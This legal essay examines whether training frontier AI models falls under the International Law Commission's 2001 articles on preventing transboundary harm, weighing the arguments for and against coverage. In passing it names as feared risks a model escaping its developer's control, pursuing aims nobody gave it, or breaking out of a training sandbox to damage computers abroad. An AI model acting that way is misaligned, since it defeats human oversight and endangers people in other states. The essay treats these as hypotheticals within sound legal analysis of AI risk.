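# Frontier AI training as a hazardous activity under the International Law Commission's 2001 Prevention Articles

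## The 2001 Prevention Articles and frontier AI training

The International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001) contains nineteen rules (the Articles) and a paragraph-by-paragraph explanation of them (the commentary). The Commission, a body of legal experts under the United Nations, adopted both in 2001. The Articles cover dangerous activities that a state may lawfully allow on its soil but that could injure people in another state. The footnotes mention oil refineries, power stations and plants that enrich nuclear fuel, among others. The state where such an activity takes place, called the "State of origin" in the Articles, has to license it beforehand, assess its risk and notify the states that it endangers.

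Training is the computation that turns data into a working AI model. The data centre where it happens poses little danger to people across the border, but the model might cause harm in other countries or help someone else cause it. If training the most capable models counts as a hazardous activity under the Articles, a few governments, especially those of the United States and China, would owe much of the world duties of licensing, assessment and warning, to the extent that the Articles bind states at all.

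### How the Commission came to write them

The UN General Assembly created the Commission in 1947 and elects its thirty-four members for five-year terms. The current members took office in January 2023, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Elects 34 Members to Serve Five-Year Terms*. Wood's *Statute of the International Law Commission* explains that governments nominate the members, but they sit as individuals and do not speak for their governments. The Commission's two tasks are codification, which means writing down precisely the rules that states already follow, and progressive development, which means drafting rules where the law is missing or thin. Wood, who was a member when he wrote, reports that this distinction never worked in practice and that the Commission now uses a single procedure for nearly everything. The Commission can only recommend, so it sends its draft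 to the General Assembly, and states decide whether to make it a treaty.

The preamble to the Articles mentions both the codification and the progressive development of international law, but no article is labelled as one or the other. This is one reason lawyers still disagree about the Articles' legal force.

The Articles grew out of a gap in the Commission's work on state responsibility, which began in 1955 and concerned what follows when a state breaks an international rule. That work did not cover cases where a state breaks no rule and takes proper care, but its neighbour still suffers harm. Roberto Ago, who led the work, pointed to nuclear and space activities as cases that needed separate treatment, according to *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). Pemmaraju was the last Special Rapporteur on the topic, the member who prepares drafts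 for the others to debate. The General Assembly recommended a separate study in 1973, as the UN Sixth Committee's *Consideration of prevention of transboundary harm from hazardous activities* records, and in 1978 the Commission put "international liability for injurious consequences arising out of acts not prohibited by international law" on its agenda.

It then took twenty-three years to finish a text. Robert Quentin-Baxter, the first Special Rapporteur, wanted above all to help states regulate dangerous activities without banning them, and treated compensation as secondary. His successor, Julio Barboza, wrote twelve reports between 1985 and 1996 and ran into the question of who should pay. Should a state answer for a plant that a foreign company really controls? India had suffered the Bhopal gas disaster at a chemical plant under the control of Union Carbide, an American firm. Barboza proposed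 a presumption that the host state knows, or could find out, the risks of what goes on in its territory. Developing countries with many foreign-run factories found this unfair. (A state that hosts a foreign AI company's data centre could make much the same complaint.)

Prevention caused less trouble, so the Commission decided in 1992 to finish that part first, and in 1997 it split the topic in two. Pemmaraju's draft on prevention passed a first reading in 1998 and became the Articles in 2001. A separate set of principles on who bears the loss followed in 2006. The General Assembly took note of both. The split explains why the Articles, which govern the period before an accident, contain no compensation scheme.

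### The four scope tests

The Commission considered attaching a list of hazardous activities and decided against it. New technology would soon have made the list out of date, and the risk usually depends on how and where somebody carries on an activity more than on what the activity is. Article 1 and its commentary set out four tests instead, and an activity has to meet all of them:

1. International law does not prohibit the activity.
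2. The activity takes place, or will take place, in a state's territory or otherwise under its jurisdiction or control.
3. The activity carries a risk of causing significant harm in another state.
4. The harm would come through the physical consequences of the activity.

The Articles would cover a pesticide factory built on a river five kilometres upstream of a border. No treaty forbids making pesticides, so the activity is lawful, as the Articles require. This requirement helps the downstream state, which can demand precautions without first showing that the factory is illegal. The upstream state has jurisdiction because the factory would stand on its territory. This holds even if the owner is foreign, since the territorial state prevails when several states have a claim to regulate. There is a risk of significant harm because a burst tank could send poison over the border, kill the fish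 and shut a town's waterworks. The poison would travel in the water, so the link between factory and harm is physical.

If the factory stood deep inside a large country, on a lake with no outlet, the Articles would not apply because no other state would face any risk from it. If it stayed at the border but the neighbour complained that cheap pesticide would ruin its own manufacturers, the Articles would not cover that harm. The damage might be severe, but it would come through prices, and the Commission added the physical-consequences requirement to exclude harm from economic policy and the like. If the factory produced nerve gas for war, which the Chemical Weapons Convention bans, the neighbour's case would be that the activity is itself unlawful, and the law of state responsibility would apply. If the factory were on a ship on the high seas, the Articles would still apply, but the State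 of origin would be the one whose flag the ship flies.

"Harm" in the Articles means harm to persons, property or the environment. The state of origin and the affected state need not share a border. The risk can be a high probability of significant harm or a low probability of disastrous harm. The second kind is typical of what the commentary calls an ultrahazardous activity.

"Significant" harm is more than detectable but need not be serious or substantial. It must have a real detrimental effect on something such as human health, industry, property, agriculture or the environment in the other state, and that effect must be measurable by factual and objective standards. The International Law Commission admitted that the term is "not without ambiguity" and left the decision to each case, as a matter more of fact than of law. States have to tolerate effects below this level, because ordinary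 lawful activity always has some effect abroad. Older arbitrations had used stronger language. The tribunal in the Trail Smelter case, about a Canadian smelter whose fumes caused damage in the state of Washington, referred to "serious" consequences.

Under the commentary, whether harm is significant depends on a value judgment as well as on the facts, and that judgment can change over time. The loss of a resource, for example, may not count as significant until science shows what the resource is good for. Among the harms AI could cause, a few deaths abroad or the failure of one hospital's computers would probably count as significant, but a vaguer effect, such as a decline in the quality of public debate, would be hard to measure by any objective standard.

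### Prevention and due diligence

Article 3 contains the duty of prevention, also called the no-harm rule. The State of origin must take "all appropriate measures" to prevent its hazardous activities from causing significant harm in other states or, where it cannot rule the harm out, to minimize the risk. The standard is due diligence, which judges a state by the care it took rather than by whether harm occurred. A government that carefully licensed the pesticide factory, inspected it and enforced the rules has met its obligation even if the factory burns down. After chemicals from the Swiss company Sandoz polluted the Rhine in 1986, the Swiss government acknowledged that it had failed to exercise due diligence in regulating its pharmaceutical industry.

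The commentary cites the *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 on how much care a state must take. The dispute concerned Confederate warships that British yards had built during the American Civil War. Britain argued that a government need only take the care it ordinarily takes in its domestic affairs, while the United States argued for diligence in proportion to the magnitude of the matter. The tribunal leaned towards the American view and objected that Britain had overlooked a government's obligation to amend its laws when they were insufficient. So a state cannot excuse a failure to act on the ground that its own statutes gave it no power to do so.

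The Commission's standard is the care expected of a good government, and it rises with the danger. Ultrahazardous activities call for much stricter policies and more vigorous enforcement. A rich state with a developed administration has to do more than a poor one, though even a poor state must keep some watch on hazardous activities in its territory. The standard also changes as knowledge advances, so a government has to keep up with technology and science. It may have to act before the science is certain if the damage could be serious or irreversible. When a private company runs the activity, the state does not have to manage operations, but it must set up and apply a regulatory framework. The company is expected to bear the cost of prevention.

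Due diligence is older than the Articles, and its legal character is still somewhat disputed. *Due diligence in early practice, the International Law Commission agenda and cyberspace* (2026), by the UN's disarmament research institute, UNIDIR, traces it through the International Court of Justice's Corfu Channel judgment. That case concerned mines in Albanian waters, and the Court held that a state must not knowingly let others use its territory against the rights of other states. UNIDIR reads the judgment as setting two preconditions: that the state knew of the potential harm, and that reasonable action could have prevented or reduced it. Some writers treat due diligence as a general principle of law, others as a separate obligation, and others as a standard attached to some other duty, which is how the Articles use it. The International Law Commission's *Due diligence in international law*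 records that the Commission took up due diligence as a separate topic in 2025 and appointed Penelope Ridings as Special Rapporteur.

### What the nineteen Articles require

Most of the remaining Articles set out a procedure for meeting the general duty. In the pesticide factory example, the upstream government must require the company to get its permission before work begins (Article 6), and it must base its decision on an assessment of the harm the factory could do across the border (Article 7). The company may carry out the assessment, but an authority designated by the government must evaluate it. If the assessment shows a risk of significant harm, the government must notify the downstream state, share the technical information behind the finding and hold back its decision for up to six months while it waits for a reply (Article 8).

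Either government can then ask for consultations about preventive measures (Article 9). The two governments look for an equitable balance of interests, weighing the factors listed in Article 10, including the degree of risk, the factory's value to the upstream state, the cost of prevention and whether the same activity could be done elsewhere or by other means. The Commission was firm that the neighbour has no veto, so if the talks fail, the upstream government may let the factory go ahead, though it must still take its neighbour's interests into account.

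The Centre for International Law's *2001 Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) contains the remaining articles. Articles 4 and 5 require the states concerned to cooperate in good faith and pass the necessary laws. Under Article 11, a state that has not been notified of an activity but has reasonable grounds to think it is at risk can request notification. If it is not satisfied with the answer, it can insist on consultations, during which it can request precautions and, where appropriate, a temporary suspension of the activity. Articles 12 and 13 cover the exchange of information while the activity continues and information for the public. Article 14 lets the state of origin withhold information vital to its national security or to industrial secrets, an exception that an AI developer's home government could clearly use. Article 15 forbids discrimination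 against foreign victims who go to court, Articles 16 and 17 deal with emergencies, and Article 18 leaves other rules of international law unchanged. Under Article 19, if the two sides cannot agree within six months on how to settle a dispute, either can demand an impartial fact-finding commission. They must consider its report in good faith but do not have to follow it.

### Custom, and why it comes into the argument

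As of July 2015, when the International Law Commission last updated its *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities*, states had concluded no treaty on the basis of the Articles. Any argument that these duties bind all states therefore has to rest on customary international law, which is unwritten. Under the Commission's *Identification of customary international law* (2018), a customary rule requires both a general practice among states and their acceptance of that practice as law, or *opinio juris*. Practice alone is not enough. For example, governments everywhere roll out red carpets for visiting presidents, but none of them thinks the law requires it.

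The duty of prevention has a good claim to be customary law, at least for the environment. In its July 2025 advisory opinion on climate change, the International Court of Justice said that states have a customary duty to prevent significant harm to the environment, and that the standard is due diligence. States must "employ all means reasonably available to them", as quoted in a University of Auckland analysis. The standard becomes more demanding as the possible harm becomes more probable and more serious, according to a passage of the opinion quoted in a Völkerrechtsblog post. The opinion was about greenhouse gases, and it does not settle whether the Articles' more detailed procedures are also custom or whether the duty covers non-environmental harm.

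### What happens in a frontier training run

A frontier training run is the computation that produces one of the most capable general-purpose AI models. It starts with pretraining, in which the developer gives the model a very large body of text, usually with code and images, and the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text (a token). After each batch of predictions, software adjusts the numbers inside the model, called parameters, to reduce the errors slightly. Training produces a file of these numbers, called the model weights, and anyone with this file and enough computers can run the model.

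Meta published unusually full figures for one large model, Llama 3.1 405B, in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Each parameter costs roughly six arithmetic operations per token (two to make the prediction and four to work out the correction), so the total is

6 × (405 × 10⁹) × (15.6 × 10¹²) ≈ 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations.

Meta used up to 16,000 specialised chips. At about 400 trillion useful operations a second per chip, the training run would take about ten weeks of uninterrupted computing. These figures are two years old and give only a sense of scale. Leading developers have since used more computation and mostly do not publish the amount.

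In the next stage, reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks such as mathematical problems or programming jobs, a person or a program scores the attempts, and the software adjusts the weights to make successful behaviour more likely. Developers have put a growing share of their computing power into this stage since late 2024. In much of this training, the model now uses tools to run code it has written, operate a computer or search the web, normally inside an isolated environment (a sandbox). Tool use matters for the legal question because the model takes actions, rather than only making predictions as it does in pretraining, and a faulty sandbox can let those actions reach computers outside it.

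During and after training, the developer's staff, and sometimes outside evaluators, test what the model can do in areas such as biology and hacking, and whether it behaves as intended. The developer often uses the model internally before releasing it, for instance to write software or to help with research on its successor. To release the model, the developer can either keep the weights on its own servers and sell access, which it can later restrict or withdraw, or publish the weights for anyone to download, after which it cannot recall them.

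Few organisations work at this level. They include OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI in the United States, and DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI in China. In most cases, the State of origin would therefore be one of these two countries. But a company can rent computers abroad, and because the commentary gives priority to territory, a third State could become the State of origin if a foreign company carried out a training run there.

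People who worry about these models mostly have three kinds of cross-border harm in mind. A model could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon. It could carry out or assist cyberattacks on hospitals, power grids or other systems abroad. Or it could escape its developer's control and pursue aims that nobody gave it.

### Three views

Almost everyone would accept that a training run is lawful and takes place in some state's territory. The dispute is about the risk and the physical consequences. One view is that the Articles cover frontier training because a small chance of disaster is enough and the deaths and wrecked machinery would be physical. On this view, the State of origin must authorize the run, assess it and notify the states at risk. The opposing view is that training is computation inside a building, that any harm would come from what people or models do later, and that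 nobody can assess the danger of a model that does not yet exist. A third view is that states never turned the Articles into a treaty, so the scope of the Articles matters less than the rules that bind states anyway, above all the customary duty of prevention.

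## The case that frontier training is covered

Nobody seems to have published a detailed argument that frontier training falls under the Articles. Lawyers who write about AI and cross-border harm mostly start from other rules or propose new ones. Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, found a gap in the literature on whether states have an international duty to address AI as a threat to human survival, and filled it with an argument based on precaution and the right to life. According to the NUS Centre for International Law's *We Need a Plan for When Superintelligent AI Breaks Loose*, the legal scholar Jon Truby invokes the prevention of transboundary harm, but to support a new UN-backed emergency plan. Maroz, in *Principles of Responsible State Behavior with Respect to Activities within the Lifecycle*, argues more broadly that existing international law applies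 fully to every kind of activity in the life of an AI system, which would include training, but leaves open which rules apply.

Coco and Dias (2024), in *'Handle with Care'*, come closest to the direct argument. They derive a duty of due diligence in the design, development and deployment of AI from the no-harm rule and the Corfu Channel judgment. They propose measures including impact assessments, testing, continued oversight and regulation, which overlap a good deal with what the Articles require. They also cite the commentary to support the view that technology-neutral obligations apply to whatever tools states come to use. But the passages they cite explain the duty of prevention in Article 3, which applies only to activities that pass the scope tests. They wrote the chapter in 2021, and their examples include biased face recognition, online disinformation and autonomous weapons.

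The case for coverage has to rest on the Articles and their commentary. It is the strongest reading a supporter of coverage can offer, and no court or government appears to have adopted it.

### "Any activity"

Article 1 names no industry. In the commentary, the International Law Commission wrote that "any activity" with the required risk and physical consequences is within scope. Some proposals would have annexed a list of activities that states could later amend. The Commission rejected the idea because a list would become outdated and would probably be incomplete. It also thought that risk depends mostly on context and how an activity is carried out, except for certain ultrahazardous activities, such as those in the nuclear field and in outer space, most of which already had special rules. States could still name particular activities in regional or bilateral agreements or in national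 law.

The Commission expected new technology and chose general tests so that the text would not need amending each time some arrived. An advocate of coverage would therefore say that the Articles can cover AI without mentioning it. They do not mention oil refineries either, which appear only in a footnote to the commentary about other treaties.

The Commission's refusal to list activities also limits what the advocate can claim. If the risk depends on context and how the activity is carried out, AI training as a class is neither inside nor outside the Articles. Training a weather model or a small translation program presumably endangers nobody abroad, so the advocate has to show the risk for a particular run or a narrow group of similar runs. Two governments that wanted more certainty could agree to treat every run above a compute threshold as hazardous, since the commentary allows states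 to specify activities by agreement.

The project that led to the Articles began with a wider aim than regulating factories and dams, although the drafters' examples suggest that they had those in mind. Pemmaraju quotes the first Special Rapporteur, Quentin-Baxter, referring to "any particular activity which is perceived to entail actual or potential dangers" of a substantial and transnational kind, and says that Quentin-Baxter was thinking of outer space, the deep oceans and weapons of mass destruction, as well as pollution. The International Law Commission later described its regime for allocating loss as "general and residual in character" and gave it the same scope as the Articles. A residual regime applies to activities that have no special rules of their own, and new technologies generally start with few or no such rules.

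This history helps the case for coverage, but it does not prove that the final text is as broad as the early plan. Pemmaraju also lists the globalization of financial markets among Quentin-Baxter's concerns, yet the Commission later excluded harm caused by monetary and socio-economic policy. In the commentary, the Commission says that it "cannot forecast all the possible future forms" of transboundary harm. That passage is about where harm might occur, such as on another state's ships or platforms on the high seas, so it supports including AI less than it seems to when quoted alone.

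The definition of harm gives firmer support. Article 2 lists persons, property and the environment as alternatives, so harm to any one of them is enough. A satellite that fell on a house would harm property without polluting anything, and the commentary mentions treaties on space objects among those that accept the principle of prevention. The deaths of hospital patients in an AI-assisted attack would likewise count as harm under the Articles, even without environmental damage. The sceptic's point about factories and dams is a stronger reason to doubt that the consequences of training are "physical" than to doubt that training is an "activity".

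### Activities that become dangerous

An activity can also come under the Articles after it has begun. The International Law Commission gave the example of a safe reservoir that an earthquake makes dangerous. Operating the reservoir then becomes an activity involving risk, even though the operator has changed nothing. The same can happen when scientists discover an existing weakness, for instance in the material of a dam.

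Both versions have a counterpart in AI. A language model of 2019 could write a few plausible paragraphs, and training it posed no obvious danger to another country. Developers have since added far more computation, reinforcement learning and access to tools, so the activity itself has changed. Alternatively, researchers might find that an established training method gives models a dangerous ability nobody had tested for. In that case, only the knowledge would have changed. Either way, a government could not rely on a years-old finding that the industry was harmless. The comparison is imperfect because a reservoir operates for decades, while a training run lasts weeks or months. It fits a developer's series of runs better than any single run.

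The commentary treats risk objectively, as the possible harm that a properly informed observer saw or should have seen at the time. A developer's underestimate of its own model's danger therefore does not exempt the training run from the Articles. The objective standard also protects the State of origin from hindsight, because later harm that no such observer could have foreseen does not prove that the training involved a risk.

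Article 3 adds a continuing duty to look for hazardous activities. The State of origin does not bear the risk of unforeseeable consequences, but under the commentary it must take appropriate measures to identify hazardous activities beyond those already recognised as dangerous. The Commission described due diligence as including reasonable efforts by a State to inform itself of the relevant facts. For a government with frontier developers on its territory, that would plausibly mean finding out which large runs the companies plan and having somebody able to judge the results of tests. It need not mean licensing every run, since licensing is required only once the activity meets the scope tests.

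This duty bears on a reform that Sayapin (2026) proposes in *International Law for a Fragile World*. He argues that due diligence should become a continuous obligation to anticipate risk, and can no longer mean avoiding clearly attributable harm once it becomes visible. An advocate of coverage could reply that the Commission wrote much of this reform into its commentary in 2001. But Sayapin asks for more than the Articles contain. He wants mandatory advance assessments for all high-impact AI systems, and his examples of harm include biased hiring software and manipulated elections, which would be hard to fit into a text about physical consequences.

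### One training run through the four tests

Suppose that an American company plans a run of 5 × 10²⁶ operations at a data centre in Texas. That is about thirteen times the computation Meta used for Llama 3.1 405B. It falls within the reference band of roughly 10²⁶ to 10²⁷ operations in GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks*, an article from the Geneva Centre for Security Policy about the most powerful systems. With 100,000 chips, each performing about 10¹⁵ useful operations a second, the run would take

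5 × 10²⁶ ÷ (10⁵ × 10¹⁵) = 5 × 10⁶ seconds, or about 58 days.

The company expects, based on tests of its previous model, that the new one will find and exploit unknown flaws in widely used software without human help. It also expects the model to give a trained biologist useful advice on making a pathogen more dangerous. During reinforcement learning, the model will write and run code in a sandbox. The company intends to keep the weights on its own servers and sell access.

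The Articles cover only activities that international law does not prohibit, and frontier training clearly meets this **lawfulness** requirement, since no treaty forbids a private company to train such a model. A later ban would take the run outside the Articles, because an earlier draft by the International Law Commission excluded conduct that "existing or future rules" prohibit. Another government that had first demanded precautions could still argue later that the run was illegal, because the commentary preserves that claim.

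The territory step is secure, but only for the training itself. The data centre is in Texas, so the United States is the State of origin. If the company split the run between Texas and a site in Canada, the advocate would argue that each state had to comply for the part on its own territory. The commentary also calls for joint compliance, where appropriate, when several states have jurisdiction over one activity. But if the harm comes from what a customer does with the finished model in a third country, an opponent can argue that the hazardous activity takes place there.

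**The legal basis for finding a risk of significant harm abroad is secure, but the facts are contested.** Suppose a properly informed observer estimates a 1 in 10,000 chance that a training run leads to an epidemic or cyberattack that kills 100,000 people in other countries. The expected toll is ten deaths. The Commission did not tell states to multiply probability by magnitude, but it set the threshold by their combined effect, an idea it took from a 1990 UN code on accidental river pollution. This run could therefore qualify. A 1 in 10,000 chance of one hospital losing its computers for a day would not, because the commentary excludes a very low probability of merely significant harm. Without that exclusion, the duties would apply to almost everything people do.

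The 1 in 10,000 figure is hard to defend because nobody can derive it from past accidents, as an engineer might for a type of dam. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, calls this problem Knightian uncertainty, meaning that the probabilities are themselves unknown, and regards the severity of AI harms as equally indeterminate. An opponent will say that the advocate made the number up, but the advocate can answer that the test under the Articles is what an informed observer would appreciate, which does not require actuarial data. Druzin and colleagues cite a 2022 survey in which over a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century at least as bad as an all-out nuclear war. This suggests that many informed people see some risk, but it concerns AI in general over many decades, so it is weak evidence about a 58-day training run in Texas. The company's own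 forecast is better evidence because it concerns this model, although it predicts what the model can do rather than what harm will result.

The advocate may also cite the Future of Life Institute's *AI Responsibility for Catastrophic Harm Act* (2026), a model bill that the campaign group wrote for American state legislatures. It classes both the development and the release of frontier models as ultra-hazardous, on the grounds that the risk of grave harm is high, reasonable care cannot remove it, and only a small number of companies profit. The Commission, however, uses "ultra-hazardous" for activities with a low probability of disaster. The bill also draws on a common-law tradition in which the operator can be liable however careful it was, while the Articles only require more care from the state. A campaign group's draft also does not show what any government accepts, so the bill is at most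 an example of how one might argue that development is dangerous in itself.

The requirement of physical consequences is the most contested step. The advocate says that dead patients and wrecked generators are physical consequences, and that the Commission meant the requirement to exclude only economic harm. The opponent replies that the harm must flow from a physical quality of the activity itself, and that a training run, which produces a file of numbers, has no relevant physical quality.

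The consequences for the advocate's case depend on which of the two contested steps fails. If the evidence of risk is too thin, the United States must still keep checking whether frontier training is hazardous, because the duty to identify hazardous activities extends to those whose danger nobody has yet properly appreciated. But better evidence of danger would not bring the training run within the Articles if harm from AI is not physical in the sense of Article 1.

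## The case that frontier training is not covered

Even if dead patients and wrecked generators count as physical consequences, a sceptic can still argue that the treaties on dangerous activities mention nothing like computing, that the risk from a general-purpose tool depends on how people use it, and that states never agreed to limits on a new industry. Nobody seems to have published this case at length, so it has to come from the Commission's text and the treaties that the commentary cites.

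### What the treaties list as dangerous

A footnote in the commentary lists seven agreements in which states specified the activities they wanted to regulate. All seven deal with pollution, industrial accidents or environmental damage. Three are worth checking for anything that resembles a training run.

The UN Economic Commission for Europe's *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* (2017), adopted in 1991 and usually called the Espoo Convention, requires a government to assess any project on the Convention's list that is likely to cause significant harm across a border, and to notify the neighbouring states. The list in the 2017 edition has 22 items, including refineries, power stations, large dams, motorways, wind farms and pig farms with more than 900 places for sows. No item mentions computers or software.

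The nearest match is the entry for combustion plants with a heat output of 300 megawatts or more, which could cover a plant powering a large run. The Texas run described earlier used 100,000 chips. At about 2 kilowatts per chip, including cooling, it would need 200 megawatts of electricity. A gas plant on the site that turned half its heat into electricity would have a heat output of 400 megawatts. In a country bound by the Convention, the plant would be on the list, but the government would study its exhaust fumes in the same way whatever the data centre was used for.

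The Industrial Accidents Convention of 1992 defines hazardous activities by a list of chemicals and threshold quantities. The Conference of the Parties' *Amendments to Annex I of the Convention on the Transboundary Effects* (2014) updated the list to match the UN's system for classifying chemicals. A data centre could come under this treaty only because of chemicals stored there, such as a very large stock of fuel.

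The third treaty is the Council of Europe's *Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (1993), which would make operators pay for damage from dangerous activities whether or not they were at fault. It defines those activities as working with dangerous substances, genetically modified organisms or micro-organisms, and treating or permanently depositing waste. Its annexes refer to European directives on chemicals and list nine kinds of waste installation. An AI model is not a substance, an organism or waste.

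The lists contain nothing like computing. Every example involves a material, an organism or a construction project that disturbs its surroundings. Under a familiar rule, general words are interpreted in light of the examples around them, so a sceptic can argue that "any activity" in the commentary means any activity of that sort.

The argument is weaker than it looks, because no examples accompany Article 1. The Commission refused to annex a list of activities, and its footnote only gives illustrations. Diplomats negotiating about pollution in the 1990s would have left AI out whatever the Articles meant. These treaties also differ in scope from the Articles. The Industrial Accidents Convention excludes accidents at military installations, but Pemmaraju told his colleagues that the Articles would cover all lawful activities, including military ones, if they caused harm across borders, according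 to a draft report by the International Law Commission (2000).

The negotiators also did not treat their lists as complete. Under the Espoo Convention, any state concerned can require the others to discuss whether to treat an unlisted activity as listed. The UNECE text suggests criteria for that discussion, including size, location and serious effects on humans. The Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to the Convention on Civil Liability for Damage* (1993) describes the lists as "indicative and non-exhaustive" and says courts could apply the treaty to an unlisted substance if it posed a significant risk.

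The limits of this openness support the sceptic's case. A court could apply the 1993 treaty to a new chemical but not to a new kind of activity, because the definition covers only substances, organisms and waste. Under Espoo, an unlisted activity is treated like a listed one only if the states concerned agree. Governments have allowed for unforeseen hazards within familiar industries but kept control over whether to regulate a new industry.

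The lists also offer some support for coverage. Many entries use size to separate dangerous projects from ordinary ones, with thresholds such as 85,000 places for broiler chickens, or at least 220 kilovolts and more than 15 kilometres for a power line. A compute threshold would work similarly. The comparison is rough, because the amount of computation predicts what a model can do less reliably than the number of pigs on a farm predicts the amount of manure.

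### The general-purpose objection

The sceptic's better argument starts from two passages in the commentary. In one, the International Law Commission explained that the duties of prevention should be "sufficiently limited" so that they would not attach to "virtually any activity". In the other, it explained that it had not listed the activities covered because risk depends mainly on the particular application, the context and the manner of operation.

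A frontier model has no particular application when a company trains it. Customers will later use the same weights to translate letters, write payroll software and plan lessons, and a few may try to use them in an attack. The sceptic argues that, on the Commission's own account of risk, the danger comes from those few uses. A government can sensibly assess a laboratory that lets a model order DNA, or a utility that lets one control a power grid, because it can examine what the model does there and what might go wrong. During training, the government can examine only the model's general ability.

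If providing a general ability were enough to bring an activity under the Articles, they would also cover steel mills, chip factories and university chemistry departments, which all supply something that a few people could use to do terrible harm abroad. No government notifies its neighbours when a university opens a microbiology course, and it would be odd to read the Articles as requiring this.

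I think this is the most persuasive argument for exclusion that doesn't depend on the meaning of "physical".

Neither passage is enough to support the sceptic's case, though. The Commission mentioned "virtually any activity" while explaining the threshold of risk it used to limit the duties, and it added no exemption for things with many uses. One more steel mill or chemistry department hardly changes anyone's ability to cause a disaster, because an attacker who cannot buy steel from one mill, for example, will buy it from another. Steel mills and chemistry departments therefore fall below the threshold.

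An advocate of coverage therefore has to show that a frontier run would create a dangerous ability that people or existing models did not already have. This is plausible for a model well ahead of its rivals, but much less plausible for one that only matches a product already on sale. The objection could reduce the number of frontier runs covered by the Articles to a handful, though it does not exclude frontier training altogether.

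Under the passage about application and context, governments are to assess the individual case. The passage does not imply that an activity with many possible applications is safe. Some of the factors they are to consider are already settled during training. The "manner of operation" of a training run, for example, would include how secure the sandbox is and who can copy the weights.

If having many purposes took an activity outside the Articles, a multi-purpose chemical plant would be outside them too, even though a burst tank there could poison a river in the next country. No sceptic would want that result. Such a plant might use the same reactors to make a painkiller ingredient, a dye and a pesticide at different times. The Espoo list includes "integrated chemical installations" regardless of what they make or who buys it.

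The sceptic can reply that the dye plant is dangerous because of what is in its tanks. A leak does the same damage whatever the dye is for, and no government assesses what customers will do with the dye. This is a fair reply, but it changes the objection, which is now that a state should not have to answer at the training stage for users' later choices. That would exclude a training run whose only danger was misuse by customers, but not one in which the model might break out of its sandbox during reinforcement learning and damage computers abroad, which is much closer to a burst tank.

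Under the Council of Europe's 1993 treaty, an operator is not liable for damage that a third party caused on purpose, provided the operator had taken appropriate safety measures. Sceptics can cite this as a sign that governments treat deliberate misuse as someone else's act. But the exemption only determines who is liable. The activity still counts as dangerous, and the operator must prove that its safety measures were appropriate.

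The same treaty covers the production of genetically modified organisms that pose a significant risk because of their properties and the conditions of the work. The Council of Europe report accepts that an organism may seem harmless in one area but prove dangerous if released in another. The negotiators were willing to regulate the production of something whose danger depends partly on where it ends up. But an organism does damage without anyone deciding to use it as a weapon, so it is a better parallel for a model that escapes than for one that a criminal rents.

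### Sovereignty

The preamble to the Articles mentions states' permanent sovereignty over their natural resources. The commentary adds that states are free to carry out or authorize activities that meet the needs of their populations. The International Law Commission recorded in 2000 that Pemmaraju proposed the preamble partly to accommodate governments that had stressed the right to development.

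A sceptic can add that whether to develop frontier AI is a question of industrial policy and defence, which states normally decide for themselves, and that an unclear text should not be read as taking that decision away from them. The Permanent Court of International Justice similarly held in the *Lotus* case of 1927, about a collision at sea, that restrictions on the independence of states cannot be presumed.

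But the preamble also describes the freedom of states as "not unlimited", and the commentary requires them to take the interests of other states into account. A model is not a natural resource, although a data centre may use large amounts of gas and water. The drafting history also gives the sceptic little support. In the 2000 debate, one criticism of the draft preamble was that it favoured freedom of action too heavily, and the final version omits the draft's reference to the UN Declaration on the Right to Development.

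The larger problem is that the sovereignty argument applies equally to an oil refinery. Refineries matter to national economies and armies, yet the Articles cover them when they endanger a neighbour. The Commission protected the State of origin in other ways, by denying the neighbour a veto and letting the State of origin withhold information for national security. The State where the hospital patients die is also sovereign. A government could reasonably use this argument to resist intrusive demands for information about a training run, but it is a poor reason to exclude the run from the Articles.

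### Consent

States never turned the Articles into a treaty, so the sceptic doubts that any government has accepted their extension to an industry that barely existed in 2001. Some of the drafters' remarks support this. Pemmaraju told the International Law Commission that the draft was essentially progressive development, because no universally accepted set of procedures for prevention existed. When the members debated deleting the words "not prohibited by international law" from Article 1, those who wanted to keep them objected that deletion would broaden the scope and therefore need the approval of states in the Sixth Committee, the General Assembly's legal committee. The sceptic argues that if removing a phrase required approval, adding an industry surely does too.

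Treaty practice supports the same conclusion. In 2004 the parties to the Espoo Convention adopted an amendment whose preamble, in the United Nations text, refers to "an extension of Appendix I". Bulgaria's Ministry of Environment and Water reports in *Convention on Environmental Impact Assessment in a Transboundary Context* that the amendment entered into force only in October 2017. Amendments to the Espoo Convention bind only the parties that have accepted them. The 2014 changes to the Industrial Accidents Convention took effect for every party within about a year, but they only updated a list of chemicals.

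The 1993 Council of Europe convention is not in force, according to the University of Oslo's treaty collection, although eight states signed it on the day it opened and it needed only three ratifications. This shows how reluctant governments can be to accept binding duties even for chemicals and waste. It also makes the treaty's list weaker evidence of what states have agreed to regard as dangerous, which is a problem for a sceptic who relies on that list.

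The consent argument rests on a confusion between the scope of the Articles and their legal force. If states never accepted the Articles, they are not bound by them for refineries either, so the objection is not specific to AI. If states are bound by a general rule, applying it to a new industry does not necessarily require new consent. In 2009 the International Court of Justice interpreted an 1858 treaty that let Costa Rica navigate the San Juan River for purposes of commerce. Nicaragua argued that "commerce" meant trade in goods, as it had in 1858. The Court held that it also covered carrying tourists, because parties that use general terms in a treaty of indefinite duration must expect the meaning of those terms to change. The term "activities" in Article 1 is at least as general as "commerce".

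Costa Rica, however, could point to a treaty that both countries had ratified. Anyone arguing that frontier training is covered has to rely on customary law, which extends only as far as states' practice and acceptance. A government could concede that Article 1 is worded broadly enough to include frontier training and still deny that it ever accepted an equally broad customary duty.

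## Whether the Articles bind states, and the case for relying on other rules

The Articles themselves are not binding, because states never turned them into a treaty. But some of the duties in them bind every state, because they were already customary law or have since become so. Which duties those are matters a good deal to a government with AI developers on its territory. A general duty to take care would leave it free to choose its methods, but if the more specific duties also bind it, it must license each hazardous training run and wait up to six months for foreign governments to reply.

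### From recommended treaty to recurring agenda item

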